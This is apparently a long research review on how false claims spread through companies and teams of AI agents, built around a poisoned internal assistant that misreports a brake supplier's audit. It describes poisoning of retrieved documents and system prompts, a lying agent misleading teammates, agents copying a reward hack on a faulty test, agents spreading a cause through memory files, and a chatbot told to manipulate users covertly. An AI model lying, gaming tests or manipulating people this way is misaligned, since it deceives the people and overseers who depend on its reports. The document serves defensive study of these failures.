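Strictly speaking, the analyst who first asked about the supplier was not in a cascade, because she had no private evidence to set aside. The term fits people further along, such as a factory manager who has seen worn brake parts but orders more because the assistant reports a pass. A false claim could also spread widely through a company where few people have contrary evidence of their own and the rest simply defer to what they are told. The cascade model would not describe that kind of spread.

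Organisations probably depend more heavily on one source than scientists do. Even in Greenberg's lopsided network, four papers reported supportive experiments and readers could choose among several reviews, whereas the manufacturer relied on a single reply. Organisations can also reuse claims much faster. The belief about β amyloid took over a decade to accumulate 220,553 citation paths, but the assistant was citing the analyst's memo after a month, and downstream agents can copy a claim without waiting for anyone to write a paper. This leaves less time for contrary clues, such as worn parts, to turn up before people act.

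Scientists also have rivals who can make their names by proving them wrong, whereas a memo comparing three suppliers has a few readers, most of whom want to get on with the purchase. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because rivals did little good in the myositis literature. Researchers didn't mention the experiments that cast doubt on the claim, and Greenberg found no paper that tried to refute them.

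The model also leaves out an attacker. Its cascades go wrong by chance, when the first few clues happen to be misleading, so no particular error is favoured. Someone who poisons an assistant can choose a claim that employees are unlikely to have any clues about. Bikhchandani and colleagues advise people who want to spread a useful innovation to persuade the best-informed person first, because others will follow. A trusted assistant is an attractive target for the same reason. The model's error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a poisoned claim would succeed.

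In other respects the manufacturer is better off than the scientists. Its employees' careers do not depend on the supplier having passed. The company can also settle the question by obtaining a document, unless someone has forged it, while researchers needed muscle biopsies and laboratory work to settle theirs. In theory, sending the inspector's finding to everyone who had used the result should end the cascade at once. Greenberg doubted that medical beliefs collapse so easily, since contradicted claims can persist in the literature and researchers still cite some papers after journals retract them.

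## What happens to a false claim inside a team of agents?

When a company connects several AI agents, a false claim can pass between them in at least four ways. In a pipeline, one agent hands its finished work to the next, which may see nothing else. In an open discussion, agents read one another's messages and can object. Agents can also pick up the claim from a note in their shared memory. Finally, software can index an agent's output as an ordinary document, which a search later retrieves as a source.

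The false audit result spread by two of these routes. The purchasing agent received it in the analyst's memo, through a hand-off, and the factory manager received it because the assistant had retrieved that memo.

### An answer that returns as a source

Suppose the attacker corrupted the assistant's system prompt but not the inspector's report. Once the software has indexed the memo, the store contains the true report on the audit and the false memo. The search ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, so a memo that gives the result in one plain sentence could easily rank above a long technical report. If the factory manager then repeats the false result in a delivery plan, the store contains two false documents and one true one.

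Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated a loop of this kind with 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are. They started with web pages that commercial AI systems had cited. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its sources, then expanded one or more of the answers into articles that were added to the sources or replaced them. They called the answers collapsed when all ten listed the same items or, for questions that did not ask for a list, when the answers they compared were paraphrases of one another. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, where new articles competed with the original pages in a search, between 74 and 83 per cent still did.

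A single article could start the process. In one set of list questions, 3 per cent had collapsed before the model saw any of its own writing. This rose to 23 per cent after one of its articles replaced one source, and to 29 per cent when its articles replaced every source. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the number of articles, even when Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

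These simulations measured loss of variety and did not test false claims. They left out questions with one correct answer and added no new human-written pages. Druck and Smith also work for a marketing firm with a commercial interest in what AI systems recommend. Still, the loop could remove well-supported information. In one simulation about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the tenth round. A model that tends to select its own writing might similarly select the memo over the inspector's report, though nobody has tested this with a false claim.

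Some designers deliberately feed answers back into the store. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) describes a system that saves an answer only if the retrieved documents support it, its citations are sound and it adds something new. The system saved 72 per cent fewer documents than an unfiltered version. At the manufacturer, such a filter should reject a false answer that contradicts the inspector's report, but it would probably save an accurate summary of a forged report.

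### One liar among five agents

Discussion among agents should be safer than a hand-off from one to the next, because one of them may know that a claim is false. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each knew what one character had seen. No agent knew every move, but together they could work out where the object ended up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box and then a green bottle, and returns to the pantry. Only the agents playing Hannah and Lucas know about the last move.

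The agents first judged privately where the object was. They then read one another's testimony and discussed it for three rounds, voting privately after each step, with "unknown" as an option. The researchers ran every story with all five agents honest, and again with one of the two final witnesses lying. Each team consisted of copies of one of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5). This gave 360 runs of each kind. A run counted as a success if at least three of the four agents other than the potential liar voted for the true location.

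Honest teams succeeded in 72.50 per cent of runs, and teams with one liar succeeded in 14.17 per cent. In about half the failures with a liar, a majority of agents chose the false location, and in the rest the agents reached no agreement. Grok-4.5 did best of the three models when every agent was honest and worst when one lied, so a company can't judge how well a team resists lies from how well it performs when every agent is honest.

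About 85 per cent of the final gap in success appeared as soon as the agents read the testimony, before they discussed it. Discussion then strengthened whichever answer the testimony had first favoured, raising the share of true majorities by 11 percentage points in honest teams and the share of false majorities by 16 points in teams with a liar.

Yan and colleagues traced each public statement by the three agents who had not seen the last move back to the testimony it relied on, to see how the lie spread. A statement that cited the liar directly was one step from the lie, and a statement that cited that one was two steps away. These agents mentioned the liar and the honest witness about equally often, but their endorsement rate reached 70.7 per cent for the liar's location, compared with 25.4 per cent for the honest witness's.

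In the first round of discussion, no agent relied on both accounts. By the second, 83 per cent of those who had relied only on the honest witness had also taken up the lie, while 38 per cent of those who had relied only on the lie had also taken up the truth. Fewer than 45 per cent of the agents who had both accounts voted for the true location. By the last round, agents who relied only on the lie were on average 2.7 steps from it, compared with 1.3 for those who relied only on the truth. The false claim gained support largely from agents repeating one another, as people did in Greenberg's citation network.

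The agents may have been reasoning soundly. The liar invented a later move, claimed to have watched for longer, or presented an old report as a new one. Each lie made the honest witness's account look out of date, and it is usually sensible to prefer the latest sighting. An agent with no way to tell which witness was lying could reasonably have answered "unknown".

In another test, GPT-5.5 teams worked without the key witness after the testimony stage. When that agent left without testifying, the other four still found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories, so they usually did not need its testimony. When it testified falsely before leaving, they found the truth in only 37. In the final round, 273 agents still cited the absent witness's false testimony, and 197 of them accepted the location it gave.

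Adding three observers with no first-hand evidence reduced false agreement but did not help teams find the truth. Observers who only read the finished discussion reached a true majority in 32 runs and a false majority in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When observers joined the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90 per cent, but true majorities also fell. The manufacturer would be better off with more uncertainty and fewer false majorities, because a purchasing agent that does not know whether a brake supplier passed its audit can hold the order.

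### Separating discussion from exposure

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which no agent meant to deceive. They gave some agents a false passage relevant to a question about common sense, ethics or general knowledge. Three agents then debated the answer. For comparison, they also had three copies of the same model answer separately and took the majority answer. The same number of copies had read the false passage in both cases, so any difference between the two results should come from the discussion.

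A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. When one of three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than voting separately. On the ethics questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points. During debate, the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the other two, who would otherwise have outvoted it.

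Debate did help when two or all three agents had read the false passage. In those cases, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than separate voting if the debaters also voted, and up to 29 points more accurate if the last speaker's answer counted as the group's consensus. Two of the models improved on every task, but Llama-3.3 improved only on some. When all three debaters had read the passage, they still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not read it.

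Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last, not because they were more persuasive than other dissenters. The group adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when that agent spoke last, and in 0 to 17 per cent when that agent spoke first.

A one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents decided by vote and all three had read the false passage. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, because the other agents had already given their answers. For the debates, Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two of the three tested models had classified as misleading, so a typical false document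 would probably do less harm in a discussion.

### When does discussion correct an error?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether truth or falsehood spreads more easily. On Becker and colleagues' common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28 per cent of the harm of giving it to all three. In Yan and colleagues' teams, the lie spread more easily than the truth.

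The most likely explanation is that agents can use their own knowledge to answer a common-sense question, but can learn where a turnip is only from witnesses. If so, discussion would tend to correct an error when the other agents have their own reasons to doubt it, and reinforce it when they have to rely on what another agent says. This is an inference, since the studies used different models and tasks, but it fits the results of both. Agents discussing the brake supplier would have to rely on what another agent says unless one of them could open the inspector's report.

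That agent would also have to speak up and be believed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

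In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. Making agents more sceptical of everyone would help them resist the lying scout, but would also make them more likely to ignore the one colleague who had read the report.

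### How the shape of the network matters

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, compared three arrangements of agents in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In a chain, where each agent passes work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time. In a star, where a central agent coordinates the others, it jumped to the whole team once that agent had adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly everyone within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the error. Some of those five had an agent assigned to review the work.

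The researchers modelled the spread with this equation:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by step t, δ is the chance that it drops the claim in one step, and β is the chance that one agent's message persuades another. The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first part is the chance that agent i already had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the claim and at least one of the agents it reads persuaded it.

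The best fit for the mesh was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent with one infected neighbour would have a 37 per cent chance of adopting the claim in the next step, and an agent with three would have a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.63³). Agents hardly ever dropped a claim. The model treats three neighbours as three separate chances to be persuaded, even if all of them are repeating one source, much like the employee in the cascade example who counted four colleagues' orders as independent evidence.

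β was 0.92 for the chain. Perhaps this is because an agent that gets all its information from one other agent, like the purchasing agent reading the memo, has little to compare it with.

Xie and colleagues derive a heuristic that an error will grow at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is a number that tends to rise as the network gains connections. In a strictly one-way pipeline, ρ is zero, so the heuristic predicts no growth, even though a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

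In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker infected only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. An internal assistant that many agents consult is in the central position. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also found that false claims grew most in networks where a few agents had most of the connections, though networks of only six agents can't have differed very much.

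*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that distance between agents gave more protection. In a team of six programming agents, one tried to convert the others to a cause, such as AI supremacy or protecting whales. Converted agents wrote the cause into memory files, which can carry it into later sessions. The cause spread much less when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest. A brief warning in the agents' system prompts stopped the spread almost completely.

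However, a cause spreads this way only if agents choose to promote it, whereas they will pass on a false audit result as part of their ordinary work. This may be why a single connection slowed the spread of the ideologies so much while Xie and colleagues' outdated notice passed easily down a chain.

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. The filter kept a planted error out of the final product in 89 to 94 per cent of runs on average, depending on how strict it was, compared with 32 per cent when agents reviewed their own work. The strictest setting used more than four times as much text processing per successful run as self-review. In a separate test with detection on but blocking off, the success rate fell to 3 per cent.

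### Copying a teammate's conduct

Agents can pick up ways of working from one another as well as claims. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told to report the problem if they could not complete the task, and not to tailor their code to the tests. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Agents could read their teammates' earlier programs and the labels in a shared record.

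Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

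Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so copying is not inevitable.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too, perhaps partly because a rejected program still showed how to pass the faulty test. A teammate's warning worked much better if the system had not already approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

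Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But every agent in these networks followed the rule on the next problem.

All the tasks were programming problems, and most experiments used one model. Still, something similar could happen in purchasing. If the ordering system accepts an order that cites only a memo, other purchasing agents that read the order log might also place orders without the audit report.

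### Chains that include people

All these experiments used teams of only AI agents, but the false audit result also passed through two people, an analyst and a factory manager. Such mixed chains may become more common. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working in the same workspace towards shared goals.

People could slow the spread or make it worse. An analyst can catch a false answer by phoning the inspector, or by remembering that the factory had trouble last year. But Bajaj and Tiganj found that models defer more to human experts than to other models, so she can also make a false answer more convincing by putting her name to it. None of these researchers measured which effect is stronger, so their infection rates can't be used to predict how far a false answer would spread in a real firm.

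The experiments also lasted for a limited number of rounds, on tasks where nobody lost money or got hurt, and the researchers usually planted the first error themselves. At a real company, a month may pass before anyone retrieves a memo. By then somebody may have noticed faulty brake parts, or the analyst who could explain where the audit result came from may have left. Many teams were made up of copies of one model, while a company may combine models from several developers that make different mistakes. Yan and colleagues' agents couldn't look anything up, but a company can give its purchasing agent access to the inspector's files.

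## How much should people and agents defer?

A purchasing agent with access to the inspector's files still has to decide when to open them. Employees and agents who never check the assistant's answers will pass on every false one they receive, but checking every answer would leave little reason to have an assistant. The middle course, calibrated deference, is to rely on a source as much as its reliability on the question at hand warrants. Philosophers disagree about how to do this when the hearer has reasons of her own. Their arguments also tend to assume that a source's past performance is a good guide to its present reliability, which is not true of an assistant that someone has just poisoned.

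### Should an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons?

On the preemption view, it should. A hearer who recognises an authority on some subject should adopt its verdict and set aside her own reasons for or against it, not add the verdict to them. The main argument for this, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, starts from the authority's track record:

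1. The authority is right more often than the hearer on this subject.
2. So when she departs from its verdict because of her own reasons, she is more likely to swap a right answer for a wrong one than the reverse.
3. So she will be right most often if she always adopts its verdict.

Suppose an assistant is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an employee's own hunches are right on 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 of every 100 questions, and the assistant will be right on 28.5 of those. If the employee backed her own hunch in half of the disagreements instead of always deferring, her accuracy would fall from 95 to 82.5 per cent.

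This shows only that careless mixing is harmful. An employee who gave each clue its proper weight would still side with the assistant against a single hunch, and would change her mind only when several independent clues pointed the other way. She would do at least as well as someone who always deferred. The argument is therefore strongest for people who overrate their own opinions. Such people seem to be common, since nearly half of the answers people gave with great confidence in experiments by Jones and colleagues were wrong.

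Lange thinks preemption looks especially attractive for AI, because some specialised systems are more accurate than human experts and do not get tired. But he argues that AI also strengthens the standard objections to preemption. One is that an authority may not have considered everything the hearer knows, and users of a system with an excellent record may assume that it has. Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community, because it discourages them from reassessing the authorities they have learned to trust. Lange adds that an AI system shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them. Christoph Jäger and others object that hearers give up their own grounds for a belief and may get none in return. For example, a doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from a machine may be right more often but understand less about her patient.

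### Lange's four reasons to hold back

The alternative is the total-evidence view, which Jäger and Lackey defend for human authorities and Lange extends to AI. The authority's verdict counts as a weighty reason, but the hearer adds it to her other reasons and keeps them all. Lange turns this into a practical rule. The user should defer to the system unless one of the following holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
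2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the rule has the same result as preemption. Preemption and the total-evidence view differ when the user knows something relevant, like the buyer in the earlier example who had heard a rumour about the brake factory. The rumour reduced the chance that the supplier had passed its audit from 95 to 89 per cent, so under either view she could believe that it probably passed. Under preemption she would give the rumour no weight, whereas under the total-evidence view she would still see an 11 per cent chance that the brakes are unsafe, which is a good reason to open the inspector's report.

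Preemption concerns only what she should believe, so a defender could answer that she remains free to mention the rumour to a colleague. But people rarely report a clue they have decided to disregard. The company needs those clues, because four of them together would have been enough to reject the assistant's answer.

### A source that was reliable until yesterday

Suppose the assistant has answered a thousand questions about suppliers correctly, and last night somebody forged an audit report on one of them. Lange adopts Jäger's definition of an authority, which requires the source to be in a better position than the hearer at the time she relies on it. By that definition the assistant is no longer an authority on this supplier, so preemption does not strictly require the analyst to defer to it. The definition protects the theory from this counterexample, but it doesn't help the analyst,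 who has no way to tell that anything has changed.

Lange's conditions do a little better. The first might have stopped the analyst, since few companies are likely to have validated their assistant on safety audits. But applied strictly, it would rule out most uses of a general assistant. Lange accepts something close to this and concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow systems for reading medical images come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation. The other three conditions depend on evidence that poisoning tends to hide. An attacker who targets one supplier leaves no pattern of errors, a rival authority can disagree only if somebody consults it, and the analyst had no contrary clue of her own.

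Both views leave out a quantity that matters here. If *r* is the assistant's accuracy when it is sound, and *c* is the chance that someone has corrupted it on this question so that it gives a false answer, then

chance that the answer is right = (1 − *c*) × *r*

A track record is good evidence about *r* but almost none about *c*. A long period without a known attack might suggest that attacks are rare, if somebody would have noticed one, but attackers choose when to attack and which question to target. The company can estimate *c* better by asking who can edit the documents and the system prompt, whether those edits are logged, and who would gain from a false answer. Few employees could answer these questions, but the people who run the assistant could.

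### Why checking is a job for the organisation

People can also act on an answer without being sure of it. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, describes a climber who has to get off a mountain before dark and has only an old rope. She relies on the rope although she doubts it, because the alternative is to freeze. Löschke argues from this case that reliance is too weak a notion for advisers, whose advice is supposed to give people reasons. Still, an employee may rely on an assistant in this way, using an unchecked answer because checking would be more trouble than it is likely to save.

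Suppose the assistant is right 99.5 per cent of the time when it has not been corrupted, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone has corrupted it on this question. A wrong answer costs £500, and checking the source costs £5 of an employee's time. The chance of a wrong answer is 1 − (0.999 × 0.995), or about 0.6 per cent. One user who skips the check therefore expects to lose about £3, which is less than the £5 cost of checking, so she is right to skip it.

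Now suppose 1,000 users ask the same question.

| | One user | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary mistakes | £2.50 | about £2,500 |
| Expected loss from corruption | £0.50 | £500 |
| Cost if every user checks | £5 | £5,000 |
| Cost of one shared check | £5 | £5 |

If everybody checked, the company would spend £5,000 to avoid losing about £3,000. But a single check, with the result sent to all the users, costs £5 and removes an expected loss of £500 from corruption alone. Sending out the correct answer would also prevent ordinary mistakes, so the real saving is larger. The saving from corruption alone exceeds the cost of a shared check once more than ten people rely on the answer.

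The two kinds of error also differ in a way the average doesn't show. If ordinary mistakes vary from one reply to the next, about five of the 1,000 users get a wrong answer, and the company loses roughly the same modest amount each time. Corruption usually costs nothing, but one time in a thousand it gives every user the same false answer and costs the company £500,000.

No individual has a reason to prevent that loss. Each user considers only her own £3, benefits if somebody else checks, and may have no way to tell the other 999 what she found. The company can see how many people and agents ask a question, and it can pay someone to verify the answer and share the result.

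The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, since nobody knows how often assistants are poisoned. But the conclusion does not depend much on it, because with 1,000 users, one shared check is worthwhile as long as the chance of corruption is above one in 100,000. The conclusion depends more on the check being sound. Opening a forged report would cost £5 and appear to confirm the false answer, and a check cannot detect changes made to a document afterwards.

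The company also has to choose which answers to check. If it checked 100 answers at random out of 10,000, it would learn a lot about the assistant's ordinary accuracy, but if only one answer were poisoned, it would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. It would do better to start with the answers that would do the most harm if they were wrong and that the most people and agents use.

The analyst should still have checked the answer. With the same error rates and a £5 check, a lone user should check whenever a wrong answer would cost more than about £830, and faulty brakes would cost far more than that. She may have skipped the check because it would have taken her a few minutes, while the company and its customers would bear the loss. The case for checking is even clearer for the purchasing agent. If opening the inspector's file costs an agent 5 pence of computing, it should open the file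 even when the expected loss is only £3.

### Helping people doubt the right answers

Researchers have tried several ways of helping people and models calibrate their trust, and most work better against ordinary mistakes than against poisoning. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, accuracy feedback taught people to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong, but it also taught them to trust one that had always been right, which left them less prepared for its first false answer. Feedback would leave people similarly unprepared for an assistant that had been reliable until it was poisoned.

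Another common suggestion is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer. Participants in those experiments had already given an answer and rated their confidence in it, but many still abandoned it. Deciding first is therefore not enough by itself. It may still have helped, but the researchers did not compare these participants with people who had formed no opinion. Deciding first would have done little for the analyst, who had nothing to base a decision on.

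Language models respond to stated uncertainty, as Kumar and Chopra's hedged notes showed, but this helps only if the assistant expresses uncertainty when its answer may be wrong. A forged report that plainly records a pass gives it no reason to hedge, and an attacker who controls its system prompt can make it sound as certain as they like.

Warnings about manipulation address deliberate deception more directly. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested them on 488 people in the United States. Participants rated how true several statements were from 0 to 100, then asked a chatbot about a topic they were unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer every participant towards a hidden, harmful aim. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

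About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply to warn that it could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM put a small tag under each manipulative reply. Users could open the reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics and good intentions by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but lowered people's intention to act on its advice by only about half of one. This fits the laptop study, in which some people distrusted the chatbot's advice and followed it anyway. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing an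 adviser's bias made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

Few of the people who saw warnings tried to verify anything. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and only 1 per cent asked the chatbot for sources or proof. They disputed the content of the chatbot's messages about six times as often as they challenged its motives.

A company could not simply install DISARM, because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the researchers had the chatbot write down which tactic it would use and why, and the interface displayed this. They also tried having a language model label the tactics from the text alone, but its labels matched those of two human readers only slightly more often than chance. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

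A forged audit report is even harder to flag in this way, because an assistant that summarises it has no plan to deceive that could be displayed. The analyst also has no view to overcome, so the false answer can convince them without flattery or emotional pressure. DISARM's approach looks more promising against a corrupted system prompt, where the model might record that it was about to mislead someone.

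### The cost of rejecting good advice

Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it did not measure how many people would reject sound advice because of a false warning. Both groups trusted AI assistants in general less by the end, after the researchers had explained the deception. If a company's assistant is nearly always right, rejecting its good advice could easily do more harm than believing its occasional false answer.

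The assistant in the worked example gives about 166 right answers for every wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one. A warning therefore improves accuracy only if it makes users more than 166 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and hardly any warning does. Even if a warning led users to reject 80 per cent of the wrong answers, accuracy would fall if they also rejected half a per cent of the right ones.

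A warning is much easier to justify if it prompts people to check an answer instead of changing their minds. A false alarm then costs £5 and a caught error saves £500, so checking the flagged answers is worthwhile if more than one in 100 of them is wrong. A useful warning would therefore link to the inspector's report, or hold the order until somebody had opened it.

Giving agents a mild warning may do little harm, since the warning Becker and colleagues gave their debating agents did no significant harm when the passage was true. But those agents could use their own knowledge to judge the passage. A purchasing agent with no other information about the audit could respond to the same warning only by checking or by holding the order.

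### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including how much weight the models should give to what they read. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with Anthropic's on character and virtue.

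*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes a rule that models must treat instructions inside tool outputs, attached files and quoted text as information rather than follow them. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. The same rules would presumably cover a message from another agent that arrives as a tool result. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's ranking of who may instruct a model is basically unchanged in the new version of the Model Spec, which also adds manipulation by third parties to the main risks.

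These rules cover instructions, so they do not help a purchasing agent decide whether to believe that the supplier passed. A new part of the Model Spec is more relevant. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI does not want models to use memories, files or tool results merely because they are available. A model should consider whether the information might be out of date or open to misreading, and for costly or unclear actions it should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

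The same caution would help a purchasing agent, though a passed audit, unlike changed bank details, is not an obvious warning sign. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the revision's new examples have answers too clear to show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A harder example might be one where someone's safety depends on a routine claim from a source that is usually right.

OpenAI also wants models to answer fully and accurately when asked how they used context. A factory manager should therefore be able to learn that the audit result came from a memo and not from the inspector, provided that he thinks to ask.

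An intruder who rewrites the assistant's system prompt to mislead its users acquires the developer's authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how the Model Spec divides authority: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The model may be unable to tell the forged prompt from the real one, so the ranking that protects an agent from a planted line in a memo would here favour the attacker over the staff. The staff's protection then depends on whether the Model Spec limits what even a genuine developer may order.

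Anthropic's constitution does set such a limit. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against those users' basic interests. OpenAI includes honesty and transparency among the Spec's five values. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover a manufacturer's internal assistant. In the previous year's Spec, OpenAI (2025) encouraged but did not require outside developers and the administrators of company accounts to follow the same principles, and Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the revision. In any case, OpenAI's promise about its own prompts does not bind an intruder.

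Models also do not always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick. A model that refuses a plain order to lie might still accept an instruction that sounds like ordinary business, such as a request to keep supplier summaries positive. A company can check how its own assistant responds by giving both kinds of instruction to a test copy and comparing the answers with the inspector's reports.

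## Do provenance labels stop false claims from spreading?

Anyone comparing an assistant's answers with the inspector's reports has to know which claims came from the assistant. The analyst's memo did not mention the assistant, so her manager and the purchasing agent had no particular reason to look further. A provenance label, which records where a claim came from and whether anybody checked it, could have given them a reason to do so.

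### What a label can record

A provenance label may name its source, prove the source with a digital signature, or trigger a rule that software enforces. A digital signature is a code computed from a document's exact text and a secret key. If someone without the key changes the text, the code no longer matches.

| What the label does | What it would record about the brake supplier | Where a summary would drop it |
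|---|---|---|
| States a source | The assistant reported a pass, and nobody opened the inspector's report | The analyst copies "passed" into her comparison and leaves out the note |
| Proves a source | The inspector issued this report, and nobody has altered it since | The assistant writes a new sentence about the report, which the inspector's signature does not cover |
| Triggers a rule | The audit result is unconfirmed, so the ordering software must hold the order | The memo is ordinary prose, with no status field for the software to read |

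If the inspector signed every report, a forgery would be easier to catch, as long as somebody checked the signature and the forger did not have the key. Signatures would not protect the company against a corrupted system prompt, because the assistant could misreport a genuine signed document. Signing the assistant's answers would not help much either, because a valid signature would show only that the false answer came from the assistant.

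Some records of where a claim came from are more reliable than others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. They distinguish links that software logs as an agent runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares, such as a citation it writes. They rate declared links weakest because a cited source may not support the claim.

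A log is better evidence of what happened, but it can still mislead. If an attacker had corrupted the system prompt, the log would accurately show that the assistant retrieved the inspector's report and then answered that the supplier had passed. Someone who saw only those two entries would probably be reassured. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that systems should instead link each key claim to the specific evidence for it and show any contradictions. In this example, the link would lead to the line in the report that says the supplier failed.

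Logs also need protection from later tampering. The descriptions of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed did not mention signatures or other such safeguards. CodeWall's agent could reportedly change Lilli's entire production database, and an intruder with that much access could also rewrite any log stored there.

### How agents lose their sources

Deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report with citations, are useful for studying how provenance labels get lost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source systems by comparing sampled sentences from each agent's output with the material that the agent had received. It counted a sentence as a mistake if the material did not support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

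In a system called MS-Agent, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 per cent of sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes from those summaries made mistakes in 70.8 per cent. The AI-Q notes came from a small model, which could explain part of the difference.

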